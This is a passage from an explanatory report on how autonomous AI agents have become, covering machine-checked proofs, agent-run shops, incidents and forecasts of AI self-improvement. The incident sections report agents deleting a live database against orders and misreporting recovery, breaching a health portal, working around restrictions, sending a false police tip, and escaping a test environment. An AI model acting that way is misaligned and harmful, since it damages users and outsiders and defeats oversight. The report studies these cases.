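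### A proof that a machine checked

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the conjecture with a two-by-two table of numbers, a and b above c and d, whose determinant is ad − bc and whose permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, either quantity has more than six billion terms when written out in full. Mathematicians have an efficient shortcut for the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

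Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof establishes that computing the permanent takes at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some positive constant c. Any polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n), and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every k, so the permanent can't be computed in a polynomial number of steps.

People seem to have contributed little to Claude's claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an unreleased Claude model found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and turned the argument into about 73,000 lines of code, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound. Neither Computational Complexity nor *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives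 a cost.

The code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that no mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released it, but three independently written checkers accepted it. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, says this certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would demand.

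Machine-checked proof offers nearly ideal conditions for an agent working alone. The checker rejects a wrong proof before anyone relies on it, so a mistake wastes only computing. Length matters little, because software examines every step and errors have little chance to accumulate. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that no person could read it all, but that the nonprofit that develops Lean declared full confidence in it a day later.

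People still have to check that Lean code states the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that statement. The greater danger is a valid proof of something other than what the paper claims. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that this code did, but a reader who saw only the word "Lean" could easily have assumed so. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

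Reading the statement is quick when the definitions are short, as they are for the permanent, but it can also be a lot of work. The statement of one theorem about finite groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones.

### A pattern in viral DNA

Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours on more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked 3,500 and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern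 resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

If every agent ran the whole time, the search used about 2,500 agent-workdays. Anthropic says an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this type of analysis, so the agents' advantage was probably that many could search at once.

The pattern should be easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but finding out what it does takes laboratory work. As of early October, nobody knew whether the system edits genes or does anything else useful. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary.

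Outsiders also can't easily check how much the agents did by themselves. Anthropic announced the finding on September 23 and said its scientists had given only high-level direction. Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the system for four years and that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as their unpublished work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them. It also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only the pattern beside it as new.

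According to CNN, Mestre said his data might have been used in training, but he didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's original report didn't include the exact prompts, whereas for the AES attack Anthropic published the researcher's messages with the typing errors left in. A similar full record would greatly help to establish how much people steered the biology agents, but it wouldn't show whether the model had seen the idea before.

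### Running a shop and answering customers

Business work can rarely be checked as clearly as a proof in Lean, but a shop's bank balance gives some measure of success. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs about $15.

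In the second phase, which Anthropic described that December, the shop used newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs, and a second agent acted as manager. Weeks with a loss became rare. Because these changes were made together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic gave more credit to fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, than to the managing agent, so the shop improved partly by becoming more like a workflow. It also remained easy to exploit. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal, who had a version in their newsroom, persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, and that shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

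In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees, that customers were as satisfied as before, and that the average time to settle a request had fallen from 11 minutes to under two. Most of the people whose work the assistant replaced worked for outside contractors, so Klarna could cut their hours without dismissing its own staff.

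In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept using its AI assistant, though newspapers reported the change as a reversal. Later that year Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of about 850 full-time employees.

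Average satisfaction can stay level while service gets worse for the people who need it most. If nine in ten customers have a simple question and their satisfaction rises from 80 to 82 points out of 100, while the rest have a difficult dispute and theirs falls from 80 to 62, the average is still 80. Klarna didn't publish figures that would show whether this happened. If it did, both of the company's accounts could be true, but its main check would have missed the failures that mattered most to its customers.

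### When agents do damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin wrote publicly that the agent told him the data couldn't be restored. He tried anyway, and Replit's recovery feature worked.

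Lemkin's order was only an instruction, like the one Summer Yue gave the agent that deleted her email, and the agent had permission to change live data. He discovered the loss quickly and recovered the records, so he mostly lost time. If he had believed the agent's report, he might have lost the records for good. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would separate development databases from live ones, so that a similar mistake would damage only a copy.

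In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Unlike Lemkin, the Australian authorities had not chosen to use the agent, and they couldn't set its permissions or watch it work. The government did not hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so it could not respond for about three months. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

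*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations rather than relying on better instructions.

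In one of those cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it did little harm, but a detective might have spent days on a more convincing tip. According to The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. As in the Medicare case, the company that ran the agent controlled the records and outsiders bore the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check too little in this situation.

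### Why famous cases can't give a failure rate

A single case can prove that something is possible. HAWK showed that an agent can find a flaw that experts missed without an expert's guidance. A case can also show how large a loss can be and which permission allowed it, which helps an employer estimate the damage an undetected failure could do. It can't show how often agents succeed or fail, because that depends on unreported attempts too. Records of routine use are better evidence of those rates.

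Companies choose which successes to announce. If a company gives its agents 1,000 famous problems and they solve 1 percent, the public hears about ten successes and no failures. Anthropic describes the HAWK and AES results as the strongest attacks it had found, and mentions improvements of less than tenfold on three other algorithms. It doesn't say on how many algorithms Claude found nothing, so the $100,000 is the cost of one success, not the average cost per discovery. Companies also have money at stake in these announcements. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced the biology finding, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards.

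Disasters reach the news for reasons such as a vivid story or an official victim. Suppose agents do 100 million jobs one year, with ten publicized disasters, and 400 million the next, with 20. The number of alarming stories has doubled, but the risk per job has halved. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Without the number of jobs those agents ran, it is impossible to tell whether that is a high rate or a very low one.

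The published disasters are also not typical of failures. No newspaper would report the accountant's false $4,800 entry even if somebody found it, so a company that reads only about disasters may protect its databases carefully but fail to check its ledgers.

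## Forecasts of how fast autonomy will grow

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over all the research at a leading AI company in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. They were closer on the next three years in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion from late November, where Erdil put the chance of runaway self-improvement in that period at 10 to 20 percent and Kokotajlo put it above 50. Erdil expects full automation to take a long time even though he co-wrote *The future of AI is already written*, which argues that it is inevitable.

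### The argument for rapid gains

Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, agents take over coding and then AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027.

In METR's trend, agents' time horizons double every few months. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extended that trend until it reached a "superhuman coder", which does coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time an AI company's best engineer needs. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up these companies' own programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

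If AI speeds up AI research, horizons will start to double faster. But research also needs computing power for experiments, so a gain in researchers' productivity produces a smaller gain in progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used an estimate that AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If the relationship is a power law, researchers would have to be about four times as productive for progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

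This feedback leads to runaway progress only if better AI keeps finding large improvements with the same computing power and data. Erdil describes the extreme version as ten years of progress in six months and doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect it.

Reliability is expected to improve as autonomy grows. Todd reports a common view that an agent able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months, in which case horizons would eventually grow faster than exponentially. A commenter on his post objected that a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily run a million-line project. Long projects probably require skills that short ones don't, but agents could acquire those skills if companies find a way to train them.

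Finally, supervision becomes the bottleneck. In October 2026 Andrej Karpathy said that people struggle to review what thousands of agents produce together. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that one of his examples was an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that people were still working out what had happened many months later. If agents keep getting faster but human review doesn't, a company that insists on it will fall behind one that drops it.

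This last step is the weakest, because a company can also respond to a bottleneck by making review take less effort or by slowing down. At least once, more capable agents led to more supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident while it strengthened security and monitoring.

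### The forecast of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts substantially because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimates that AI alone now makes that progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

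All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only the runs that match today's acceleration | February 2027 |
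| Straight-line growth in AI's "research taste", its judgment about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence. Most of that evidence comes from one company, which removed much of METR's supporting material. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed badly, and Lifland and colleagues haven't settled on an explanation. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as adding that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times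 as more data arrived.

An AI researcher counts as superhuman, roughly, when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. The company might still do better with both, so reaching this milestone would not show that human supervision was no longer useful.

### What the laboratories have predicted

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He also said that OpenAI might totally fail at the second goal, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

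In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and being able to do such tasks doesn't mean usually completing them. A month later, OpenAI's agents were finishing only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

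OpenAI also describes the 2028 researcher as working under human supervision. If the company meets its target as written, it will have built a very capable supervised tool.

In March 2025, Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called that forecast unlikely to come true. There are a few months left, and AI has since proved famous theorems, but METR concluded in November that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the odds of AI improving itself recursively by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 5, 2026* (2026).

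These people see unreleased models, so they know things that outsiders don't, but they also sell the products and need investors. Their plans may change. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express.

### The argument for a slower path

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" forecasts that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but that its effects will take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan separates four stages that move at different speeds: models gain an ability, companies build products around it, early users work out how to use them, and whole organizations rearrange themselves. He says the fourth stage hasn't really begun even in software.

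He cites the electrification of factories as a precedent. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator but kept the belts and gears, and they gained little. The large gains came when they reorganized the factory around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, which took 40 years.

This is good evidence that the economy will change more slowly than the models do, but weaker evidence about autonomy. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, whereas a programmer can turn off Claude Code's approval requests with one keystroke. People could stop checking a particular task long before anybody redesigns the company around AI. Narayanan himself thinks the framework holds only if nothing like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

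Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the November debate, gave a different reason for delay in a June 2025 essay. He argued that people become useful at work mostly by learning from their mistakes over months, which language models don't do. He gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, by 2028. He also gave even odds that an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

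Agents now keep notes between tasks, which helps. After November's mistake, the accountant's agent could record that this supplier sometimes makes two deliveries. It would still have to work out the general lesson, which is to look in other people's inboxes. Kokotajlo replies that weaknesses such as needing too much data will disappear once AI research speeds up. That may be true, but it assumes that research can speed up a great deal while those weaknesses remain. Patel has also shifted his position, and said in the debate that he had himself explained why extreme superintelligence could come soon.

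A third reason for delay is that training works best where software can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a faster trend in three of four measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was a set of machine learning problems that allows an agent five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of early data for these problems, so it may have missed a change.

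Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check than on METR's suite, though its author had expected a factor of four. The same post estimates that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are one-half to one-third as long as METR's, and OpenAI's success rates imply an even larger shortfall.

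However, slow progress on hard-to-check work doesn't rule out fast progress in AI research, where a training run produces a score that makes results easier to check. Agents might take over much of the research at Anthropic while an accountant elsewhere still reviews every email an agent writes to a supplier.

### How earlier predictions have done

*AI 2027* deserves credit for making enough dated claims to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

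| Claim about 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best agent scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was by October |
| Agents sold as personal assistants struggle to win widespread use | They did |

Overall, the forecasters found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing slightly faster than in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only two-thirds as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

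The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that 65 percent is too generous because it relies on benchmark scores and data center construction. The score was only 17 percent for how much AI speeds up AI research, the item closest to the scenario's main claim. Nine months after that scoring, the same authors judged this item to be ahead of schedule. The speed-up may have grown suddenly, but part of the change may come from measuring differently, since the early figures were rough estimates and the new one comes from benchmark growth at a single company.

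Their forecast dates have also moved back and forth. In January 2026, newspapers reported that the group had moved fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, but employers shouldn't plan around a date that has shifted by years in a few months.

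Sceptics have been less accurate about what agents can do. In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents "just don't work" and spoke of a "decade of agents" rather than a year. The first claim was out of date by December. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he had by then gone from writing 80 percent of his code by hand to leaving 80 percent to agents.

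His forecast of a "decade" has held up better, because it concerned how long the remaining problems would take to solve. In January he still advised watching agents "like a hawk" on code that matters. He complained that they make wrong assumptions, build on them without checking and don't ask for clarification. The false $4,800 entry fits that description quite well. In October 2026 he said most professionals still saw only a modest gain.

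Forecasters in a 2025 survey predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned that year. Businesses are evidently paying for AI sooner than expected, which is some evidence against the view that autonomy will grow slowly. But we can't tell from a subscription whether anyone checks the AI's work.

The consulting firm Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. The forecast can't be checked for another year, and checking it will require a count of projects that includes those companies abandon without announcing it. A high cancellation rate wouldn't prove that agents fail. A company that tries ten cheap agents, cancels six and keeps four that each replace a week of work a month has done well. Gartner itself was still optimistic about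 agents, predicting that they would make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028.

### When would an agent reach a working week?

Suppose the best agent now has an 80% horizon of four hours. Naam gives that figure for Claude Mythos Preview, and it is at the low end of what GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of one working week suggests. A 40-hour week is ten times as long, so reaching it would take about 3.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours in 12 months, at about the end of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate, it would take 23 months, until late 2028.

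Neither date is a forecast of when firms would stop checking agents' work. An agent with an 80% time horizon of 40 hours still fails one in five week-long tasks. In the earlier cost example, leaving a four-hour job unchecked was cheapest when the agent's success rate was above about 93 percent if an undetected failure cost $2,000, and above about 99.4 percent if it cost $20,000. The table extends the type of curve METR uses to those success rates, with the slope fitted to Claude Opus 4.6.

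| Milestone | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success on a 40-hour task | 12 months | 23 months |
| Four-hour job cheapest unchecked, $2,000 loss | 10 months | 20 months |
| Four-hour job cheapest unchecked, $20,000 loss | 32 months | 63 months |
| 80% success on a 40-hour task, starting from 16 minutes | 26 months | 51 months |

For the same agent and job, the larger loss delays the switch by about two to three and a half years. The third row is very uncertain because nobody has measured horizons at such high success rates. The last row starts from the 80% horizon calculated from OpenAI's own tasks, which may resemble a company's work more closely than benchmark tasks do.

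Real firms will also supervise agents more or less than the table indicates. Some already let agents work unsupervised where mistakes do little damage, as with the Salesforce leads. Others will keep a reviewer for legal reasons even after she costs more than she saves.

Forecasts of autonomy depend as much on which measure is extrapolated as on the assumed growth rate. For example, the same four numbers from OpenAI's data produce two incompatible forecasts for December 2027. Between March and October 2026, unaided success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, the success rate will reach about 87 percent by December 2027. Over the same period, the 80% horizon calculated from OpenAI's data rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. If that growth continues, the horizon will be about 24 minutes in December 2027.

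### The observation that would divide the two sides

Narayanan also expects capabilities to keep improving rapidly, so another record on METR's chart would do little to settle the debate. The two sides disagree most about what ordinary companies will do after capabilities improve. A useful measure is therefore the share of agents' payments, messages to outsiders and changes to live records that take effect without human review at companies that don't build AI.

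As a rough baseline, Anthropic found some sign of human involvement in 73 percent of actions by its customers' agents in early 2026. If the 80% horizon starts at four hours, it will pass 40 hours by the end of 2028 at either doubling rate. Someone who expects AI to automate all white-collar work by then should predict that people will check very few of agents' consequential actions, while someone who expects adaptation to take decades should predict that people will still check most of them.

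A drop in how often companies check agents' work would support forecasts of fast growth in autonomy only if losses from undetected failures stayed low, because companies can also stop checking when they get tired of it.
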